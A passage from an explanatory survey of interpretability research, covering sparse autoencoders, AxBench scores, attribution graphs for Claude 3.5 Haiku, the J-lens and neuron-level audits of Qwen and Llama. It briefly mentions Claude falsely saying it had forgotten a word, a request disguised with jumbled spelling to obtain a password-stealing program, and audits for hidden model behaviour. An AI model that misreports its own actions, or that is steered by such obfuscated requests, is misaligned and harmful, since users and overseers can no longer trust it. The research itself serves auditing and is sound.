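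Maxime Méloux and colleagues generalised the warning in their 2025 paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity, because they had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux's team points out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, give plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives. A dictionary with millions of entries is especially prone to this problem, because searching it will nearly always turn up something that looks relevant.

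### Simple methods that do better

Most early papers on autoencoders did not compare them with methods that do the same job with less computation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders on detecting whether a text contains a concept and on steering a model to write about it. The tests used two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained on those models. The 500 concepts came from published descriptions of the autoencoders' own features, which should have given the autoencoders an advantage.

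One rival method, difference in means, averages the model's activations over texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it. Another, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on the same activations. These methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and falls sharply if the text doesn't express the concept, ignores the instruction or reads badly.

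| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Asking the model to write about the concept worked far better than changing its activations. For detection, the last row is not much better than guessing (0.5), but the score rose to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept. So much of the failure came from the descriptions, which a language model had written automatically. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the descriptions, because they tend to name particular words and miss abstract meanings. Gao's team had described how this happens. The description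 "stop" still gets a high score for a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

Even the best features only matched a word-counting method that uses no information from inside the model, which is weak support for using them as detectors. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection but worse than the autoencoder at steering, which shows that the two are different problems.

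In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar trouble with a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests that were not in their training data. Classifiers built from autoencoder features did worse on the new kinds. So did a probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations, which suggests that the copy had lost some of the relevant information. The team made autoencoders a lower priority, a significant decision because it had built Gemma Scope, which took more than 20 percent as much computing power as training GPT-3. In the same month, Anthropic published work based on transcoders, a related tool that imitates what a layer computes instead of copying its activations.

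### Better labels, and the case for discovery

Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) argue that AxBench underestimated autoencoders. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a feature fired often on posts tagged "baseball" and rarely on others, they labelled it "baseball". They kept at most the 50 best matches for each site and chose a suitable steering strength for each feature.

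On several sites, the features steered Gemma about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. LoRA had scored 0.615 on AxBench, so this was a large improvement on 0.165, though prompting was still better.

The comparison is biased in the autoencoder's favour, though. Wu and colleagues tested every method on the same 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good feature, then compared the results with the old LoRA score. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. The paper shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but it doesn't show that there is one for every concept a user might need.

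Before selecting a feature for steering, the researchers normally checked that it affected the model's output in the expected way. When they skipped that check and chose features only by what activated them, steering worked nearly as well. A label based on what activates a feature therefore also predicted its effect on the output, as one would expect if the label describes something the model uses.

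Kenny Peng and colleagues offered a different defence in 2025, arguing that autoencoders are poor tools for acting on concepts people already know about but good for discovering unknown ones. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must first decide what to look for. The base64 feature is a good example of one found without that step. Another comes from an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and Claude replied that it had. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict was active. When the researchers strengthened it, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. The researchers doubted that they would have thought to build a probe for inner conflict.

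The defence is plausible, and it fits the scores on AxBench, where every concept was named in advance. It also sets a lower standard, because a tool for discovery can miss most of a model's features and still be useful, provided that researchers confirm each finding by other means. Certifying that a model has no dangerous feature requires a complete dictionary, and no autoencoder has come close to producing one.

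As of 2026, researchers still use autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but few now expect them to fully explain a model. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the whole effort to reverse-engineer large models had advanced too little, and that researchers should focus on narrower problems in safety.

### Which failures belong to the networks

The poor detection scores on AxBench and in Google DeepMind's tests are the easiest results to attribute to the autoencoder rather than to the network it was used to study. A linear probe computes only one weighted sum of the same activations the autoencoder uses. If the probe can detect a concept reliably and the autoencoder cannot, the information was there in a simple form and the autoencoder failed to extract it. If anything, the probes' success is evidence that the networks are partly legible, although finding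 a concept in the activations does not explain how the network computes or uses it.

Dead features and underestimated activations were engineering faults, and Gao's team largely fixed them within weeks of the Claude paper. The effort hypothesis predicts this kind of progress. Better tools might explain the remaining error in GPT-4, but until they do, it is consistent with both hypotheses.

The number of features is the clearest evidence that the networks themselves, and not just the tools for studying them, make explanation hard. A model that can discuss millions of rare subjects has to store something about each of them, and no tool can make that list short. The XOR network has one feature worth naming, which a person can check in a minute. At that rate, checking only the 12 million working features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 100 years of full-time work. People might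 cope with a list that long by searching it, as they do with an encyclopedia, so its length alone does not make a model inexplicable.

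## Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing single answers step by step

A dictionary of features lists things a model can represent, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released the previous October. Wang's team had looked for the circuit behind a whole task, while the new method tries to explain one answer to one prompt (the text someone gives the model). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine of the model's behaviours.

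### Building an attribution graph

Wang's account of GPT-2 small covered the attention heads but not the layers of neurons, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Ameisen's team took the heads' behaviour as given and tried to explain the MLPs.

It is hard to work out how one feature of a sparse autoencoder affects another, because each feature typically combines many neurons and each neuron applies its own non-linear rule. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as an alternative. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output, using a few features from a long list. These features replace the neurons, so researchers can trace effects from one feature to the next.

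Ameisen's team used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer.

aₘ = JumpReLU(Eₘ xₘ)

ŷₙ = D₁ₙ a₁ + D₂ₙ a₂ + … + Dₙₙ aₙ

Here xₘ is the residual stream at layer m, aₘ lists how active that layer's features are, and ŷₙ is the imitation of the MLP output at layer n. JumpReLU works like ReLU but also turns small positive totals into zero. Training adjusts the weights in E and D to make the imitation accurate while using few features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, and an average of 235 were active for each word piece. It missed 21.7 percent of the variation in the MLP outputs.

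Errors like this build up from layer to layer. When the team replaced all the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, the most likely next word stayed the same on only half of a set of test passages. They therefore build a separate stand-in for each prompt. They run the original model, freeze its attention patterns, which record how strongly each head attends to each earlier position, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The stand-in then gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, but this match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder missed.

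Freezing the attention patterns makes the arithmetic between features simple. The total that a feature receives, before JumpReLU, is a sum of separate contributions.

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a feature that makes Claude say "Austin" receives input from three sources (the numbers here are invented). A Texas feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3, a "say a capital" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, and an error term that nobody can interpret contributes 1. Half of the total of 6 comes from the Texas feature, and a sixth comes from the error term. An attribution graph maps all such contributions, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

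The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A program removes the parts that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features with similar roles by hand.

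The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in Claude itself and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They choose the labels and groups before measuring the effects. The test is fairly coarse. "Suppressing" a feature usually means pushing it to a negative value, which never occurs in normal use, and the researchers try several ranges of layers and keep the one with the largest effect. Some effects on other features also result automatically from the way they make the change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers.

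### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", partly by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin, which operates alongside this two-step route.

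When Lindsey's team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude gave answers that were not capitals. In the most persuasive test, they first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain.

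However, the swap does not rule out that the Texas features stand for a loose collection of Texan things that already includes Austin, and the California features for a collection that includes Sacramento. In that case, Claude would not need a second step to find the capital.

Transcoders can also misrepresent the number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model whose workings were known. The transcoders sometimes replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that behaved the same way, and the penalty on active features encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar with a prompt about Copenhagen. Transcoders trained separately for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, but the cross-layer version hid this. Since the fault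 removes intermediate steps, it could have created the shortcut but is unlikely to have created the Texas step.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows separate paths working at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer as "near 92". Another handles only the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to "ends in 5". Together these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

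The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. A network of this type needs such a step because a feature's total before JumpReLU is the sum of one contribution from each number. The following is therefore always true:

total for 1 + 4, plus total for 2 + 3 = total for 1 + 3, plus total for 2 + 4

A feature that detects sums of 5 should be active for both problems on the left and neither on the right. But if both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the network can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. It first has to detect particular combinations of inputs.

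When Ameisen's team suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, Claude answered 91, although 6 + 6 would have given 92. The graph correctly predicted that only the last digit would change, but it didn't reliably predict the new digit.

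The same table entry was also active outside arithmetic problems, in a list of academic references where Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey's team replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. This is better evidence than the original sum because a feature identified in one setting had the expected effect in a very different one.

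Claude's method partly resembles the rotating clocks of the modular addition networks. Ameisen and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers partly as waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. Some of Claude's features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit this pattern.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the answer 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them, which it did by imitating explanations in its training text. So asking a model how it works is not a substitute for looking inside it.

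### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Lindsey's team had expected to find that it picked "rabbit" at the end, since a model that produces one word at a time might write most of a line before looking for a rhyme.

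These features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Changing the features at any position other than the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. Claude ended the next line with the added word in 70 percent of cases. For example, after a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One line listed as a success ends in "hare" after they added "rabbit", so the features may represent the animal as well as the word.

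The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right features for the others, or Claude does not always plan.

### Why an explained answer is not an explained model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present only successes, and even these cover a small fraction of what Claude does on those prompts. They give no rule for what counts as satisfying, so another team might get a different share. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and Ameisen and colleagues write that understanding one takes "considerable time and effort".

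Error terms can hide the whole explanation, as they did when Claude refused a user's request for a password-stealing program, disguised with jumbled spelling and capitals. At the jumbled words, the graph consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

A different failure is that the graphs don't show why attention heads attend to particular words. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude predicts "Sally", but the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not that a head attended to it because it had followed "Aunt" the first time. Induction heads do this, and Wang's team included them in the name circuit, so here the newer method explains less than the older one. Similarly, when Claude chose 1945 from three options as the year the Second World War ended, the graph did not show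 how it identified the right one.

The graphs also become less reliable across more layers. When the team made the same changes in the stand-in and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

The Dallas graph covers only one prompt. A different prompt has its own attention patterns and error terms, and may use different features. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Many features could be labeled "say 'during'", but each works only in some contexts, and a larger transcoder splits them into even narrower features.

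A description of the whole model would need connections that hold for every prompt. The transcoder provides fixed weights between its features, but many of the large ones link features that are never active together, so they have no effect on what the model does. After filtering these out, the researchers found a mostly readable circuit for adding two numbers from 0 to 99, where they could check all 10,000 problems, but they found the fixed connections hard to understand for most other behaviour.

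### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that needs much less compute. It turns an activation from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in that layer's residual stream would alter the last layer's, at the same position and all later ones. They average the results over a thousand passages of text to get a grid of numbers, J, which they apply to any activation h from that layer.

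lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

W is the model's own final set of weights, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. An attribution graph gives exact contributions for one prompt, while the J-lens averages over many prompts to find what an activation generally leads the model to output. The J-lens does not require training a second network.

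Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions. When they swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else, Claude answered 6.

Gurnee's team repeated this kind of swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the expected new answer in 54 percent of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70 percent. Swapping the intermediate concept, such as the country, took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as its capital. This supports a real second step, because the two swaps should work at the same depth if the representation of a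 country simply included its capital, a possibility the first Dallas study had left open.

Tests with the new tool, the J-lens, supported two other findings from 2025. For a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light," so the planned rhyme again influenced an earlier word. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

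The word "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations the J-lens finds have a similar function, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, Claude said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

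Claude therefore also keeps track of the language in a way that the lens did not capture. The J-lens representations account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations. They are disproportionately important for questions that take several steps, but much routine processing happens elsewhere.

### What has become easier since 2025

Researchers outside Anthropic can now do much of this work. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs for any model that already has transcoders, and lets users test the graphs by changing features. Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, jointly published replications and extensions. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* applies the method to ESM2, a model trained on proteins instead of language.

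Researchers outside Anthropic have also tested the J-lens. Anthropic invited several experts to review the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, reports that he and two junior researchers reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens built from only 25 short passages. This is good evidence that the findings are not specific to Claude. On some prompts, though, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the case for two separate steps is weaker there.

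The evidence for hidden intermediate steps is also more systematic. Researchers picked the Dallas example from their successes, whereas the 2026 swaps were tested over a set of questions. Even so, 30 to 46 percent of the swaps did not produce the expected result. In a related experiment, Gurnee's team found that swaps tended to fail when the original concept appeared only faintly in the lens.

The team has made some progress on attention, identifying a small group of heads that pass J-lens representations from one position to another. In one test, they planted a concept in Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude normally reported the concept in 54 percent of trials, but in only 9 percent after the researchers switched those heads off. They have not worked out what causes a representation to enter the workspace.

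The J-lens explains little of what the error terms had left out. It gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it has a separate entry only for things that the model's vocabulary covers with a single word or word piece. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses. He distinguishes tools that find a model's variables from tools that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens in the first group. It can show that Claude reached 21 on the way to 49, but not how Claude added 4 and 17.

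## Qwen and Llama: the return to single neurons in language models

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the J-lens all interpret a model indirectly, through either a second network or a grid of averages. In 2026 several teams tried reading a language model's own neurons instead. Most researchers had given up on that approach three years earlier, largely because of two discouraging results.

One came from OpenAI, where Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, about 1.7 percent, captured more than half the variation in their neuron's activation, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes. Cammarata describes this as the project's most generous measure. The other result came from Anthropic, where a rater scored the neurons in Bricken's one-layer model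 out of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

### Trading researchers' hours for computing power

Studying the curve detectors in InceptionV1 took about two months for every ten neurons. At that pace, one team would need about 5,000 years to study the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Bills and his colleagues wanted a method that did not require a person to examine each neuron.

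GPT-4 first received passages that made a neuron fire, with the activation marked at every word piece, and wrote an explanation. It then received the explanation and passages without the activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire at each piece. A program compared the predictions with the real activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on four word pieces are 0, 0, 8 and 4, and GPT-4 guesses 0, 0, 8 and 0. The squared errors add up to 16. Guessing the average, 3, every time would give a total of 44. GPT-4's guesses remove 28 of that 44, so they explain about 64 percent of the variation.

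A low score can mean that the neuron is hard to describe or that GPT-4 described it badly. The 1.7 percent therefore depends on both the neurons and the labelling method, and a better method can raise it without any change in the network.

The guessing is expensive because a large model has to reprocess every test passage for each neuron. At the rate Bricken's team estimated for features, testing every neuron in the GPT-2 study on one passage of about 4,000 word pieces would cost at least $38,000, and a single passage is a poor test of a neuron that rarely fires.

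In 2024 Dami Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, trained smaller models to describe neurons and used them on every neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, nearly 459,000 in all. Other researchers could then look up a neuron's description instead of paying to generate one.

A labelling model that sees a fixed set of passages can only summarise them, but an AI agent that can run experiments can also write a new passage to test its guess and revise the description if the neuron doesn't activate. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used research agents this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team works at Goodfire and includes Cammarata, and the paper is the technical companion to his essay.

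### The two poles of a modern neuron

A ReLU neuron, like those in the XOR network, either fires or stays at zero. Each neuron in Qwen and Llama models instead computes two weighted sums of its inputs, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them.

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. It returns large positive inputs nearly unchanged, returns nearly zero for large negative inputs, and never goes below about −0.28.

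| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| −2 | −1.5 | −0.24 | 0.36 |

When the gate is open (positive), the neuron can fire strongly in either direction, depending on the up value. Researchers call the two directions the neuron's poles. When the gate is closed, the activation is usually small.

The neuron then multiplies its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation therefore subtracts the vector. If adding the vector makes some words less likely, a strong negative activation makes them more likely.

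Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes the word "John", both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when the activation is negative, so anyone who collected the passages with its highest positive activations would miss what it does. The automatic description from Choi's project, which covers what makes the neuron fire, does not mention John either.

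### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata's essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of its poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

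Each pole is counted separately, so a neuron with one function at each pole counts as two successes, even though the two functions may be unrelated. The model has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so the small share that nobody can explain still amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

The percentages also depend on whether the auditor counts weak activations. One neuron fires strongly on Donald Trump and more weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another fires on the Titanic and more weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. An auditor who counts only strong activations would conclude that each neuron responds to one thing, while one who includes weak activations would find several related things. Cammarata thinks that including weak activations would mostly add related things rather than arbitrary ones. In the sets he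 has examined more closely, counting strong activations, closer to 97 percent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, though he says the samples were small. He removed the overall score from a draft but restored it because early readers felt lost without a rough number.

Some of the apparent failures came from faults in the auditing tool. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until the researchers noticed that it was often detecting that "boat" would come next. The tool had missed this because it used only the words before the activation. Cammarata writes that apparently unrelated functions nearly always turn out to be related on closer inspection. That may be true, but rechecking only the failures can only raise the score, so a fair audit would include an equally careful check of the poles that passed.

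Weak activations may also have their own function. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) assigns concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. Altering only the range linked to a concept changed how the model handled that concept, with much less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron caused. If different ranges have different functions, a count based on strong activations will miss some of them.

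Besides comparing the texts that activate a neuron, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later parts of the network use its output. They then group the cases into modes. Two passages about different subjects can belong to one mode if the neuron serves the same function in both. Most of the neurons they studied have a single mode, or one that matters overwhelmingly more than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

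This is a better criterion than resemblance, because a person can find some resemblance between almost any two texts. But someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode, and a looser rule gives fewer modes.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes each time it fires. They used the J-lens to turn output vectors into words, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against one form of superposition, in which a neuron's output vector combines unrelated concepts such as "car" and "dog". Such a neuron would push the model towards both whenever it fired, even if only one was in the text.

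But the result for the "John" neuron depends on the phrase "at once". The neuron responds to hackers' software and to the New Testament, which most people would call unrelated, but it passes the test because it promotes the same word in both cases. Its output vector is fixed, so later layers receive the same signal from it either way and must use other information to tell the two Johns apart. A lens that translates vectors into words will also tend to merge two things with the same name into one concept.

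Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the text positions the lens averages over contribute very noisy values. They also report that a version which sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the bad ones finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Testing descriptions on new text

Counting jobs requires someone to judge what a job is. Predictions are easier to check, and Tigges's team made several kinds from their agents' descriptions.

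In the detection test, a judge model read the description and a passage, and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. That is impressive compared with the GPT-2 study, but random text makes the test easy, because the judge can pick out passages that activate a Colorado neuron just by noticing their subject. The test would be harder if the alternative were passages about Utah, or passages about Colorado that don't activate the neuron.

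The problem is worse for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge misclassifies 5 percent of the passages that activate it and 5 percent of those that don't. Among a million passages, the judge correctly selects 950 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron and wrongly selects 49,950 others. Fewer than 2 percent of the selected passages would activate the neuron. The description could still be correct, but it would not be enough on its own to find out when the neuron fires.

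The simulation test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the researchers measured how much of that damage they could undo by substituting activations that a model had guessed from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, the guesses recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage. For instance, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible repair lowered it by 0.08, the guessed activations would lower it by about 0.058.

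This tests the strength of each activation as well as its presence, and gives credit only for what the network uses. But it leaves out weak activations. It also tests one neuron at a time, so it does not show how much the errors would add up if the network ran on descriptions of all its neurons at once.

The agents also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion word pieces. They probably couldn't have done this if their descriptions had only listed familiar examples. But the texts may also contain extra things that happen to raise the activation. Feature visualization misled researchers about the cat-and-car neuron in this way, by adding whiskers and fur to a V shape.

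testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that everything depends on which texts the researchers tried. People want interpretability partly to foresee what a model will do in situations unlike its training, so a description that works on ordinary documents has passed only the easy part. The post suggests trying random strings of words, prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard for an explanation, which is whether it tells people more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would.

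A neuron that detects Colorado does badly by that standard, since anyone can see that a prompt mentions Colorado, but one that reveals an unstated step does better.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps. Their paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenges the belief that finding small circuits requires learned features.

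Earlier comparisons underrated neurons partly because they measured the wrong numbers. They used the output of a whole layer, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Every neuron that fires adds its output vector to that list, so a single neuron can change all 4,096 entries. A circuit that depends on one neuron then looks as if it depends on thousands of components. Arora's team instead measured the neurons' activations, before the model adds up the vectors, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

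The researchers tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", and "The parent" with "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". To find the neurons responsible, the researchers gave each one a score.

score = change in activation × slope

A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the two versions of a sentence, multiplied by the slope, which is how much the lead of "are" over "is" grows for each unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "parents" and 0.5 for "parent", and the slope is 0.4, its score is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.

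The slope is hard to measure because it changes with the activation. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two sentences (ten in this study) and needs a separate backward pass through the model for each. The team instead used RelP, which freezes part of each non-linear rule. For example, SiLU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input, and RelP holds that factor at its value for the current sentence. The rule then becomes multiplication by a constant, so one backward pass is enough.

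For each kind of sentence, the team found the highest-scoring neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs, using the original model with nothing frozen. When they replaced the activations of all the other neurons with averages, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating those 200 instead removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, so the circuit was also nearly complete. The model has almost 459,000 neurons, and the study counts the same neuron separately at each word position. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

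Neurons can do as well as learned features here, and studying them doesn't require training a second network. They also need no error terms, because they are part of the model itself. A circuit made of autoencoder features needs these terms to account for whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku they sometimes hid the whole explanation.

But choosing a verb form is a narrow task, and the researchers found a separate circuit for each kind of sentence. Wu, Tonin and Cevher had found that GPT-2 small uses almost entirely different circuits for some sentence templates on this task. Also, a list of 200 neurons shows where the computation happens but not what each neuron contributes.

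The team came closer to an explanation when they repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama. They found small groups of neurons that represent single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by changing these neurons. Anthropic had needed a transcoder with millions of features to show this in Claude. Because two such different methods found the same intermediate step in models from different companies, the step is less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

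Earlier researchers had found that the recall of a fact is spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that one usually has to change many neurons before Llama gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, however, so a person can still follow the recall as several readable contributions. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A researcher who has worked out what an output vector means in one layer therefore does not have to start again in the next, which makes circuits much easier to read.

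A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Single neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. AxBench found a similar detection result for autoencoders, which, unlike neurons, have to be trained separately. The post also reports that neurons help auditors find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model.

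### How many neurons a model needs at once

Readable neurons are of limited use if every word depends on a million of them, so Tigges's team measured how many of their model's activations were unnecessary.

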